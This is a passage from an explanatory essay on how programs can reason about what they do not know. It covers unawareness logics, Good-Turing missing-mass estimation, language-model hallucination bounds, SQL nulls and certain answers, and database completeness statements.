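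How far the result applies to real programs depends on its assumptions. It still holds if beliefs need only be consistent, not true, so false entries in a program's store don't matter. Fine admits that positive introspection is controversial. Without it the result fails, because every pattern of ignorance across the levels becomes consistent and a person can know of their second-order ignorance. For programs, the assumption about logical consequences seems even less plausible, because no program with limited time draws all of them. *We don't know we don't know* develops a logic of assertion in which someone can be justified in asserting their second-order ignorance even though they cannot know of it.

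### A theorem against unawareness

In Fitch's and Fine's proofs, the agent can formulate p. Economists became interested in agents who cannot formulate p, or who never think of it, because people write contracts without foreseeing everything that matters to them. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who contracts to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say they know that they don't know.

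Economists usually model knowledge with a fixed set of states, each of which is a complete description of how things might be. The table of three possible worlds for Ann and Bob was a small model of this kind. A statement corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and two statements that are true in the same states count as one. Dekel and colleagues add an operator U, for "is unaware of", and leave open what it is, apart from three conditions. With ⊤ standing for anything true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not", the three conditions and a common assumption about knowledge are:

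| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Up → (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp) | Whoever is unaware of p does not know p, and does not know that they do not know it |
| KU introspection | ¬KUp | Nobody knows that they are unaware of p |
| AU introspection | Up → UUp | Whoever is unaware of p is unaware of being unaware of it |
| Necessitation | K⊤ | Everybody knows whatever is true in every state |

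Together these imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of p, so Up.
2. AU introspection gives UUp.
3. Plausibility, applied to the statement Up, gives ¬K¬KUp. The agent does not know that they do not know that they are unaware of p.
4. By KU introspection, ¬KUp is true in every state. In this kind of model, that makes it the same item as ⊤.
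5. Step 3 therefore amounts to ¬K⊤, which contradicts necessitation.

Dropping necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues prove that if we assume instead that whoever knows p also knows anything p implies, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. They also try a very mild assumption, that whoever is aware of p knows obvious truths about it such as "p implies p". Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

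Before this theorem, several economists had hoped to model unawareness just by dropping negative introspection. Their standard example adapts a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man breaks in, the dog barks and Watson knows there is a human intruder. If a dog breaks in, the cat howls and Watson knows there is a dog. If nobody breaks in, Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and considers all three cases possible. He then does not know that there is a human intruder, and does not know that he doesn't know, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But the model also implies that Watson knows that he does not know that he is unaware of it, which he could not know if the possibility had never occurred to him.

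### What this means for a program with fixed possibilities

Suppose a designer gives the address-book program a table of all possible situations, covering every combination of the colleagues' possible telephone numbers. The program can be uncertain about any of the numbers, but it can't be unaware of a distinction that the table makes. The table doesn't distinguish between possible e-mail addresses for Ada, so nothing in the program corresponds to being unaware of that distinction. If the designer adds e-mail addresses to the table, then under the definition of K the program knows that Ada's address either is or is not a particular one, as if it had always had the concept.

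Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to these models' use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of something, the agent's descriptions should omit it. An observer with a larger table of states can find what the program is unaware of by comparing the two tables, but the program has only its own. Adding a row labelled "something else" lets the program reserve some probability for surprises, which may be sensible, but the row contains no information about what they would be.

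A question can also end unawareness. In an example from the same paper, a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Similarly, a user who asks for Ada's e-mail address supplies the missing word. A program that checks the question's words against its own vocabulary can then report a gap it couldn't have found alone.

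### Ways around the theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it shows that standard state-space models preclude unawareness. Step 4 requires the conditions to hold in every state of the model. But some states only describe what an agent considers possible, and the analyst makes no claim that the world could be like that. For example, a model of people who wrongly think each other irrational needs states in which they are irrational. Dekel and colleagues had themselves proposed a repair in which "p or not p" can fail in such subjective states. Fritz and Lederman ask why the conditions on unawareness can't fail there too.

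Fritz and Lederman add that at least one condition must fail in some state. To represent that an agent does not know something, a model usually includes a state where it is false. By step 3, an unaware agent does not know ¬KUp, so the model needs a state in which ¬KUp is false, and there the agent knows that they are unaware of p. Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states in which necessitation holds throughout, the other three conditions hold in one designated state, and the agent in that state is unaware of something. I find no logical gap in the reply, but it requires the unaware agent to consider a rather odd state possible. They say that such a state needs no meaning beyond its role in describing what the agent knows.

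They also prove a new result: even in a single state, an agent who is aware of anything is aware of everything, provided that whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of both parts and whoever is aware of "not p" is aware of p. In a standard model, p is the same item as "p and ⊤", so an agent who is aware of p is aware of ⊤. The agent is then aware of the negation of ⊤, which is the same item as "that negation and q", and so is aware of q, whatever q may be. They respond that being aware of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts for it, or being able to process it, and argue that the condition about "and" fails for some of these meanings. Programs that store sentences can avoid this result in another way, since they need not treat two sentences as one item because both are true in the same states. "Ada has a telephone" is true in the same states as "Ada has a telephone, and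 she either has an e-mail address or has none", but only the shorter sentence is in the program's vocabulary.

The model that economists use most often in applications comes from a 2006 paper by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper. It replaces the single set of states with a family of sets, each with its own vocabulary. For the address book, one set would describe only telephones and a richer one would describe telephones and e-mail. A projection turns each rich state into a poor one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. The world may be in a rich state while the program considers only poor ones, in which a statement about e-mail is neither true nor false. Statements in this model also have a subject matter, so a trivial truth about e-mail differs from a trivial truth about telephones. This blocks step 4, which treated all trivial truths as the same.

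Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, keeps one set of states but lets some of them leave questions open. His version of the Watson story has a state that settles nothing about the dog and two more specific states, one in which it barks and one in which it doesn't. Watson is aware of all three when the dog barks, but only of the unspecific state when it doesn't. To be aware of an event, he must be able to divide the possibilities he is aware of into those where it happens and those where it doesn't. When the dog is silent, he can't do this for barking or for his own unawareness of barking.

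The theorem does not apply to Holliday's model because plausibility fails in one kind of case. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every state, so it expresses the trivial event, which Watson knows. Holliday thinks it is a fallacy to infer from this that Watson must have the concept of barking. A student can be aware of a number without being aware of every other number that could be used to calculate it. We can therefore keep plausibility if we do not apply its second half, about not knowing that one does not know, where "I do not know it" is trivially true.

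Holliday also separates unawareness from error. Some models define an agent as unaware of p if it does not know p and does not know that it does not know p. An investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable fits that definition, even though he has the firm's profitability in mind. He may instead be unaware of a sophisticated kind of fraud that hides the losses. Holliday proves that unawareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief, by giving two models in which the agent knows and believes the same things but is aware of different things. A complete list of what a program knows and believes would therefore not always be enough to work out what it is unaware of.

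These models let an observer describe an unaware agent without contradiction, but they don't give the agent the missing concept.

### Knowing that there is something, without knowing what

Dekel and colleagues found it quite plausible that Watson should know there is something he is unaware of, as long as he does not know what it is, but their language could not express this. In 2006, Halpern and Rêgo presented a language that could in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. In their example, a doctor sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows she is unaware of some things that could help the patient and that the oncologist is aware of them, but she could not name one.

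Their logic builds on earlier work by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, which attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. Ax means that x is on the list. An agent *explicitly* knows a sentence, written X, if the sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible and is also on the list. Halpern and Rêgo added quantifiers that range over sentences, which gives two different statements:

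X ∃x ¬Ax

∃x X ¬Ax

The first means that the agent knows there is some sentence it is not aware of. The second means that there is a particular sentence that the agent knows it is not aware of. The first can be true when the second is false, just as a program can know that somebody teaches a course without knowing who.

In another of their examples, an investor and a broker both know that a stock index is likely to rise. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list does not contain the sentence about Amazon, but it does contain "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not". The investor explicitly knows that sentence, and it gives him a reason to let the broker manage the money. (To keep the definition from going round in circles, the quantifiers range only over sentences that contain no quantifiers themselves.)

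This extra expressive power makes the logic undecidable. Halpern and Rêgo show how to translate first-order sentences with one two-place predicate into it, so it has the same limit that Church and Turing found in first-order logic. *A logic for reasoning about knowledge of unawareness* (Agotnes and Alechina, 2014) avoids this by replacing the quantifiers with two operators. One means that an agent is aware of everything, and the other that an agent is aware of everything another agent is aware of. A program could use them to state "I am not aware of everything" or "I am not aware of everything the oncologist is aware of". The resulting logic is less expressive but decidable, and it still covers all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples. Testing whether a sentence can be true is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required grows only moderately with the sentence's length, though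 the time may grow much faster.

Another defect of the 2006 logic was that, under the usual assumptions about awareness, an agent could never be unsure whether it was aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, corrected this by letting each possible world have its own language. The agent is aware of the same sentences in every world it considers possible, but one world's language may contain only those sentences while another's contains more. If the agent considers both worlds possible, it does not know whether it is missing anything.

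### Expecting more surprises

Most programs should probably start with that kind of doubt, and these logics do not say what should lead a program to give it up. The doctor has good grounds for thinking that the oncologist knows more. A program might find grounds in its own history. Suppose the maintainers of the address book have extended its vocabulary three times, for mobile numbers, then e-mail addresses, then video-call names. Before each extension, the program lacked a concept it turned out to need, and nothing in its records showed this. By induction, it should expect that its present vocabulary lacks something too. Neither Fitch's proof nor Fine's result about lists rules out this conclusion, because the conclusion names no particular truth and Fine's result concerns statements the program can already formulate. People reason similarly about their mistakes. Holliday mentions work by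 Yifeng Ding on a modest agent who believes that at least one of her beliefs is false but does not know which.

Any vocabulary lacks words for something, so the argument is worth making only about things the program needs for its job. Both the past surprises used as evidence and the conclusion should be limited to those things.

It is also unclear whether past surprises make further ones more likely. Three extensions, each of which removed a gap, might mean that the original design was poor and has more gaps, or that the maintainers have now dealt with most of them. A book that lists the telephone numbers of a chess club's members may be finished, while one meant to cover every way of reaching people will keep falling behind as long as people invent new ones. To judge whether gaps remain, the program therefore needs information about its subject as well as its history. Statisticians can estimate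 how much of a source remains unseen, but they too need assumptions about how its items turn up.

The history also contains only the surprises that somebody noticed. A program with no recorded surprises might have an adequate vocabulary, or its users might have given up asking. It could treat the empty record as evidence of completeness only if it had reason to think that a missing concept would have shown up. People make the same kind of assumption when they conclude that they have no older brother, because they expect that they would have known about him.

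## Estimating how much has not been seen

A program that counts how often it comes across each thing can estimate how much it has yet to come across, without identifying any of it. Suppose the address book starts empty, and a clerk adds a colleague's number the first time a caller asks for that colleague. After 1,000 requests, the log shows that callers have asked for 120 colleagues exactly once. The program can estimate from these figures that the next caller has about a 12% chance of asking for somebody who isn't in the book.

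This chance is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item drawn from a source is of a kind not yet seen. In the example, each request is a draw and each colleague is a kind. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the estimate at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) reports that geneticists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, and that forensic scientists need it when a suspect's DNA profile matches a crime stain but appears in no database.

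### Counting what turned up once

Pick any of the 1,000 requests and imagine that it came last. It would have been a request for somebody new only if none of the other 999 was for the same person, that is, if callers asked for that person exactly once. This is true of 120 of the 1,000 requests. If the order of the requests doesn't matter, the chance that the last one is for somebody new is therefore about 120/1,000, or 12%. One more request changes little, so the chance is nearly the same for the next one. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

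missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

*Forking* (2026) states the exact relation behind it. Suppose each request has probability p of being for a certain colleague.

1. The chance that none of n requests is for this colleague is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none is, the colleague adds p to the missing mass. On average, then, the colleague adds p(1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The chance that exactly one of n + 1 requests is for this colleague is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because the one request can come at any of n + 1 places.
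3. Dividing the second figure by n + 1 gives the first. Adding up over all colleagues, the average missing mass after n draws equals the average number of kinds seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

The program never needs to know p for anybody, or how many colleagues there are.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for any source, the estimate from n draws has a bias of at most 1/n and, in large samples, a mean squared error of at most about 0.62/n. With 1,000 draws, the typical error is 2.5 percentage points in the worst case. For the address book, if callers asked for 60 colleagues exactly twice, the formula gives a smaller typical error of about 1.5 points, so the true figure is probably between 9% and 15%.

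A very small missing mass is harder to estimate accurately. Favaro and Naulet prove that no method can guarantee, for every possible source, an error that is small in proportion to the missing mass. If callers had asked for every name in the log at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but the true chance of a new name might be one in 5,000 or one in 50,000. An estimate of zero therefore cannot replace a completeness statement.

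With few draws, one more or one fewer repeat can change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses a case in which a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three of the 15 answers were one-offs, so the estimated chance that the next answer would be new was 20%. If one of the "Saudi Arabia" answers had been "Qatar" instead, the estimate would have been 13%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when one-offs make up more of the sample.

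The missing mass in this case measures how varied the model's answers are, not how often they are wrong. A model that named the same wrong country every time would have a missing mass close to zero. Variety may still be a useful warning sign, and *SENECA* (2026) uses missing-mass estimates to detect incorrect answers on six sets of questions.

### Shakespeare's unused words

Estimating the number of unseen kinds is much harder. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words. They counted every distinct spelling as a separate type, so "girl" and "girls" are two. That gives 31,534 types, of which 14,376 appear once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing mass is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, so about one word in 62 on a newly found page of Shakespeare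 would be new.

Suppose instead that somebody found a second body of work as long as the first. Good and George Toulmin had published a formula in 1956 for the number of new types to expect. Write n₁ for the number of types seen once, n₂ for those seen twice, and so on:

new types ≈ n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

To see where the alternating signs come from, take a word that Shakespeare would use λ times on average in a body of work this long. If its appearances are random, the chance that it is absent from the first body and present in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the bracket turns this into

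e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2 + e^(−λ)λ³/6 − …

Apart from their signs, the terms are the chances that the word appears exactly once, twice and three times in the first body. Summing over all words gives the formula. For Shakespeare, the running total starts at 14,376, drops to 10,033, rises to 12,325 and settles at 11,430 new types, with a standard deviation of 178. An older method by the statistician R. A. Fisher and two colleagues assumes a particular mathematical shape for the word frequencies and gives almost the same answer, 11,483.

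The agreement ends when the imagined discovery is longer than the known works. For a discovery t times as long as those works, the formula multiplies the first term by t, the second by t², the third by t³ and so on, which makes the total very unstable when t is above one. Efron and Thisted therefore computed the smallest and largest numbers of new types that would fit the word counts, allowing each count to be off by about one standard deviation.

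| Size of the discovery, compared with the known works | Fewest new types | Most new types |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 times | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 times | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | no limit |

Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he didn't use. Neither this count nor any other count of unseen things can be given an upper limit. Suppose he also knew a million words so rare that each would turn up, on average, once in a million bodies of work of this size. Only about one of them would have appeared in the known works, so the word counts would look practically the same whether or not he knew them, even though the number of unseen words would differ by about a million. The missing mass would barely change either, because all million words together would account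 for about one word in 884,647.

Very rare kinds can thus add a great deal to the number of unseen kinds but almost nothing to their total probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) therefore treats estimating the number and estimating the probability as fundamentally different problems. For most programs the probability is more useful, because it is how often they will encounter something new.

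Fisher's method fits the word counts extremely well, but it predicts that new words would keep appearing indefinitely, which cannot be true of one person's vocabulary. A formula that fits all the data a program has seen can therefore still give a wrong estimate of how much is missing.

### Two incomplete lists

A program without repeat counts can sometimes compare two lists. Suppose reception and the IT department keep separate address books. Reception's has 200 people, IT's has 150, and 100 people are in both. IT's book therefore contains half of the people in reception's. If being in one book makes no difference to the chance of being in the other, IT's book should also contain about half of everybody, which makes about 300 people in all:

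total ≈ (size of first list × size of second list) / (number in both) = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

The two books together cover 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 of the estimated 300 people, so about 50 are in neither. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, and the people on none of the lists are usually called the "dark figure", according to *Words, words, words* in Significance. The program has estimated the number of these unknown gaps but cannot identify any of them.

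The estimate will be too low if the books are not independent and tend to list the same people. Suppose the firm really has 400 people. Independent books of these sizes would share about 75 names, since 200 × 150 / 400 = 75. But they might share 100 if, for example, people with desks in the main building are more likely to be listed in both. The program would then calculate a total of 300 and report 50 people missing, when 150 are.

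The estimate can also be too high if people on one list are less likely to be on the other. In a firm of 260, the two books would share about 115 names if they were independent. But IT might have left out some people because it knew that reception had them. If the books share only 100 names, the program again reports 50 people missing from both, when only 10 are.

In the extreme case, IT copies all 150 of its entries from reception. All 150 names are then in both books, so the estimated total is 200 and the program concludes that nobody is missing, even though the second book has added no information.

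The program can't tell from the lists which of these situations it is in. Firms of 260, 300 and 400 people can all produce lists of 200 and 150 names with 100 in common. Somebody has to know how reception and IT compiled the lists. A third list lets a statistician check whether pairs of lists depend on each other, but the estimate still requires some assumption about the people missing from all three.

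The program also has to recognise when both books list the same person. If ten of the shared names are spelled differently, it finds only 90 matches. It then estimates a total of 333 people and counts 260 in the books, so it reports 73 missing instead of 50.

### Facts that appear once in training

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The text contains many facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

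Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes errors of this kind. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of all the other questions. No pattern helps the model to guess.
- The training text contains no errors. Each example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and "I don't know" never counts as an error.
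- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The questions that the model later receives come from the same source as the training questions.

Let s be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Let W be the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then with a probability of at least 99%,

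error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The first term, the Good–Turing estimate applied to facts, estimates how often the source would give an answer the model has never seen. The second and third terms are small when there are many possible wrong answers and a lot of training text. With s = 20% and 100 million examples about birthdays, they are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so if δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 points, and the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

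The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all responses with a modeled probability above 1 in W and how often the source gives those responses. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining should keep δ small, because if it were large, just scaling those probabilities up or down could improve the model's predictions.

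Abstention affects the lower limit through δ. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and abstains on the rest. Suppose s is 20%, and a model has memorised every birthday in its training text and abstains on all the others. All its responses are ones to which it assigns high probability, but the source gives those responses only about 80% of the time, because the other 20% are birthdays the model has never seen. So δ is about 20 percentage points, and the lower limit falls to zero. Under the theorem, a model can avoid these errors only if it abstains more often than its training text does.

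Including many examples of "I don't know" in the training text doesn't help enough. A model that imitates such text learns to abstain about as often as the writers did, but they abstained when they lacked a fact, which may not be when the model lacks it. Later training can teach a model to abstain more but makes it less well calibrated, and most of the tests that developers use still give more credit for guessing than for abstaining.

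In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with capital cities. Many birthdays appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of all birthday facts. Most capitals appear many times, so s is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong. But they also invent books and articles, although most real publications appear repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists. The theorem can't explain those errors, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

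In 2023, Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar limit for models that produce text without receiving a question and cannot abstain (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2024). Their example is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes.

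Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this earlier version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films, varying how often each statement appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay below the share of facts seen once.

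They then trained small language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training increased miscalibration and cut false statements by about 40%. False statements fell by only 8–10% in two GPT-2 models, and only when the repetition came at the start. T5-Small did no better when asked for a particular person's details. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model more likely to write about facts it has learned with confidence, but a model can't choose its subject when a user asks about somebody obscure.

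These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect in small models with tidy data, but they don't give an error rate for a commercial system. Anyone who has the training text can estimate how much the model will lack by counting the facts that appear only once, but the model itself has no record of those counts.

### What a model knows but has not produced

The same statistics can estimate how much information a program has but hasn't yet shown. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 30,000 times each to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two other reference works, treated names that led to the same web page as one theorem, and counted how often each came up. They then used a smoothed form of the Good–Toulmin formula, which Efron and Thisted had applied to Shakespeare, to predict how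 many more theorems each model would name if asked 100 times as many questions.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older ChatGPT-3.5, but more of them were rare, so its estimated total is higher. The models had named between 19% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 84% (Llama 3 70B) of their estimated totals. Anyone who treated a model's list as complete would be applying the closed-world assumption to its output, and would often be wrong.

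The totals should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals rely on extrapolating by a factor of 100. Efron and Thisted found that Shakespeare's word counts provided very little information for extrapolating beyond a factor of ten. The totals also depend on the wording of the request, since clearer instructions produced more theorems. In addition, a model that can name a theorem may not be able to state or use it.

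### When the next draw is different

All these methods assume that future draws will resemble past ones. Efron and Thisted warned that their predictions would fail if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare turned out to be business letters. If the firm in the address-book example opens a new office next week, the old log won't reflect the change, and the 12% estimate will be too low. Users of a language model may also ask about things its training text doesn't cover, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when they do.

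The draws must also be fairly independent. If every caller rings back twice and asks for the same person, hardly anybody will appear in the log exactly once, and the estimate will fall towards zero even though the book is no more complete. The estimate can be too low even with ordinary text. In *Forking*, an estimate computed from training text closely followed how the rate of new continuations fell as a phrase became more common, but it was too low throughout.

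Unawareness causes a different problem, because a program can count only the kinds of thing it records. If its log has a column only for names, it does not record that a caller wanted an e-mail address, so the missing mass covers unseen people but not unseen kinds of information. A program that stored every request word for word could estimate how often a new kind of request will come up. Somebody would first have to decide which requests count as the same kind, just as Efron and Thisted had to decide whether to count "girl" and "girls" as one word.

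An estimate of the total also doesn't show which information is missing. The address-book program can look up each name when the request arrives and see whether it is there, but a language model has no list to check. Suppose a model correctly estimated that it lacks the answers to 20% of the birthday questions it will receive, and abstained on a random 20% of them. It would still guess on 16% of all the questions and withhold answers it knew on another 16%.

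## Databases and robots built to record their own gaps

An estimate of how much information a program is missing doesn't identify which items are missing. That takes a record of each gap, which databases have been able to keep for about fifty years. A *null* is a marker that fills a cell when there is no value for it. In the address book, Ben's telephone number cell would contain a null. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) recounts that Codd made one of the first proposals for nulls and combined them with a third truth value. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has both.

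### SQL's "unknown"

In SQL, comparing anything with a null gives "unknown" rather than true or false. Even comparing two nulls gives "unknown", because the missing values may or may not be the same. "Unknown or true" is true, since one true part is enough, and "unknown and false" is false. "Unknown or false", "unknown and true" and "not unknown" are all unknown.

These rules are sensible, but SQL selects only rows for which the condition is true, so it leaves out rows that give "unknown" as well as those that give "false". *No More Nulls!* (2023) gives a minimal example in which a query for all rows where x equals x omits every row where x is null.

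Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Logic of Incompleteness*, shows how this can go wrong in a shop's records. The shop has three orders and two payments. One payment is for order 1, and the other has a null in place of the order number. To find the unpaid orders, a clerk asks for every order whose number is NOT IN the payments table. SQL takes the orders one at a time:

1. Order 1 is in the payments table, so "not in" is false.
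2. For order 2, SQL compares 2 with 1, which gives false, and 2 with the null, which gives unknown. "False or unknown" is unknown, and so is its negation.
3. Order 3 gives unknown in the same way.

The condition is true for none of the orders, so the result is empty, and the clerk will probably conclude that there are no unpaid orders. But if each payment covers one order, two payments can't cover three orders. The result would still be empty if there were more orders. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) explains that a NOT IN query of this kind returns nothing whenever the inner list contains a null, so the result would be empty even if only one payment in a million had a null.

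### Certain answers

In the late 1970s, database theorists proposed a stricter standard. A *certain answer* is one that is correct whatever values the nulls stand for. Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, use this standard to judge SQL. In the shop's records, the null could stand for any of the three orders:

| The null stands for | Unpaid orders |
|---|---|
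| Order 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Order 2 | 3 |
| Order 3 | 2 |

No order is unpaid in all three cases, so the list of certainly unpaid orders is empty, as it is in SQL. But at least one order is unpaid in each case, so the certain answer to "Is any order unpaid?" is yes. SQL gets this question wrong because it only checks whether its list is empty. A program that computes certain answers can know that there is an unpaid order without knowing which one, just as it could know that Ann or Bob teaches a course.

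When a value is missing, SQL can return an answer that may be wrong or omit one that must be right. In a version of the example by Guagliardo and Libkin, a customer called Mary made a payment whose order number is null. If a clerk asks which customers have paid for none of the listed orders, SQL returns Mary, although she may have paid for order 2. If the clerk asks who made a payment either for order 2 or for some other order, SQL leaves Mary out, although her payment must have been for one or the other.

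SQL's designers wanted speed, and computing certain answers is coNP-hard, so for some queries the time probably grows exponentially with the size of the database. Guagliardo and Libkin describe a compromise that replaces each query with two. One returns only certain answers but may miss some, and the other returns everything that might be an answer. For the unpaid orders, the first returns nothing and the second returns orders 2 and 3. A program with both results could report that no order is certainly unpaid but that these two may be, which is more useful than an empty table.

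In tests on a standard business benchmark, with databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, half of the queries rewritten to find certain answers ran less than 4% slower than the originals. Some ran over a thousand times faster, because they quickly detected that there were no certain answers while the originals kept searching for wrong ones. The rest ran at half the original speed on the smallest databases and a quarter on the largest. An earlier rewriting had looked just as efficient in theory, but some of its queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows.

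In tests on smaller databases, every original query returned some answers that were not certain, even when only 0.5% of the values that could be missing were null. Guagliardo and Libkin chose queries containing a negation, which is where SQL's errors arise, so these results don't show how often ordinary queries produce errors.

### What a null leaves out

Certain answers treat a null as a value that exists but is missing, but people also use nulls in other ways. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses. A null may mean that a column doesn't apply, that nobody has any information, that the data are dirty, or that somebody knows the value and prefers not to record it. In the address book, a null beside Ben's name could mean that he has no telephone, in which case there is no gap. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*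 (2014) shows how to give three of these meanings separate markers in an SQL database, but whoever enters the data has to know which one applies.

Aref and colleagues propose removing nulls from query languages. Each column would get its own table, and Ben would appear in the table of names but not in the table of telephone numbers. A program could still find this gap by comparing the two tables, but the comparison wouldn't show why the gap exists.

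They would also drop "unknown" and return to ordinary two-valued logic, which gives the same results on over 99% of the queries in two standard benchmarks. Under their rule, a comparison between an order number and a null is false, so the clerk's query would return orders 2 and 3. The shop might then send a reminder to a customer who has already paid, even though the result looks better than an empty table.

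### Missing rows

The conclusion that at least one order is unpaid depends on the payments table having no missing rows. If the clerk forgot to enter a third payment, customers may have paid for all three orders. Certain answers allow for every possible value of a null but not for missing rows.

A null can mark a missing value only in a row that exists. A payment that nobody entered has no row, so nothing in the table shows that it is missing. This is why England's health authorities could lose thousands of Covid-19 test results in 2020 without an immediate warning. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give the example of asking a knowledge base which astronomer discovered the most planets. If Geoffrey Marcy is missing from it, it may return somebody else's name, and the answer will look normal. They don't name a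 real missing entry because whenever they did so in earlier publications, readers added it.

Completeness statements deal with missing rows by recording where there are none. Amihai Motro formalised them in 1989, and Alon Levy developed a way to work out from them whether the answer to a particular query is complete (Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*). The test, set out in a later patent, Levy (1999), in *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, is whether inserting any of the rows that might be missing could change the answer. Suppose the shop has no nulls, and its manager records two statements:

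- The orders table contains every order placed in March.
- The payments table contains every payment for an order placed in March.

The program can then show that its answer to "Which March orders are unpaid?" is complete and correct:

1. Any order missing from the orders table is from another month, so inserting it would add nothing to the answer.
2. Any payment missing from the payments table is for an order from another month, so inserting it would not remove a March order from the answer.
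3. No row that might be missing can change the answer.

The proof fails for "Which of Mary's orders are unpaid?", because Mary may have placed an April order that the clerk never entered. The answer might still be complete, but the program can't guarantee that. Software that builds on this work can look for a narrower question that the database can answer completely, such as which of Mary's March orders are unpaid.

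In *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases*, Nutt and Razniewski extended the method to databases with both nulls and missing rows. Their work grew out of a project to build an information system for schools, where some schools might have submitted all their data and others only part.

### Planning programs that record what they have checked

People wrote the shop's completeness statements, but a program can also add its own as it gathers information. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks by issuing UNIX commands. *Efficient Sensor Management for Planning* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the softbot's planner, XII, and two problems that the open-world assumption causes for it.

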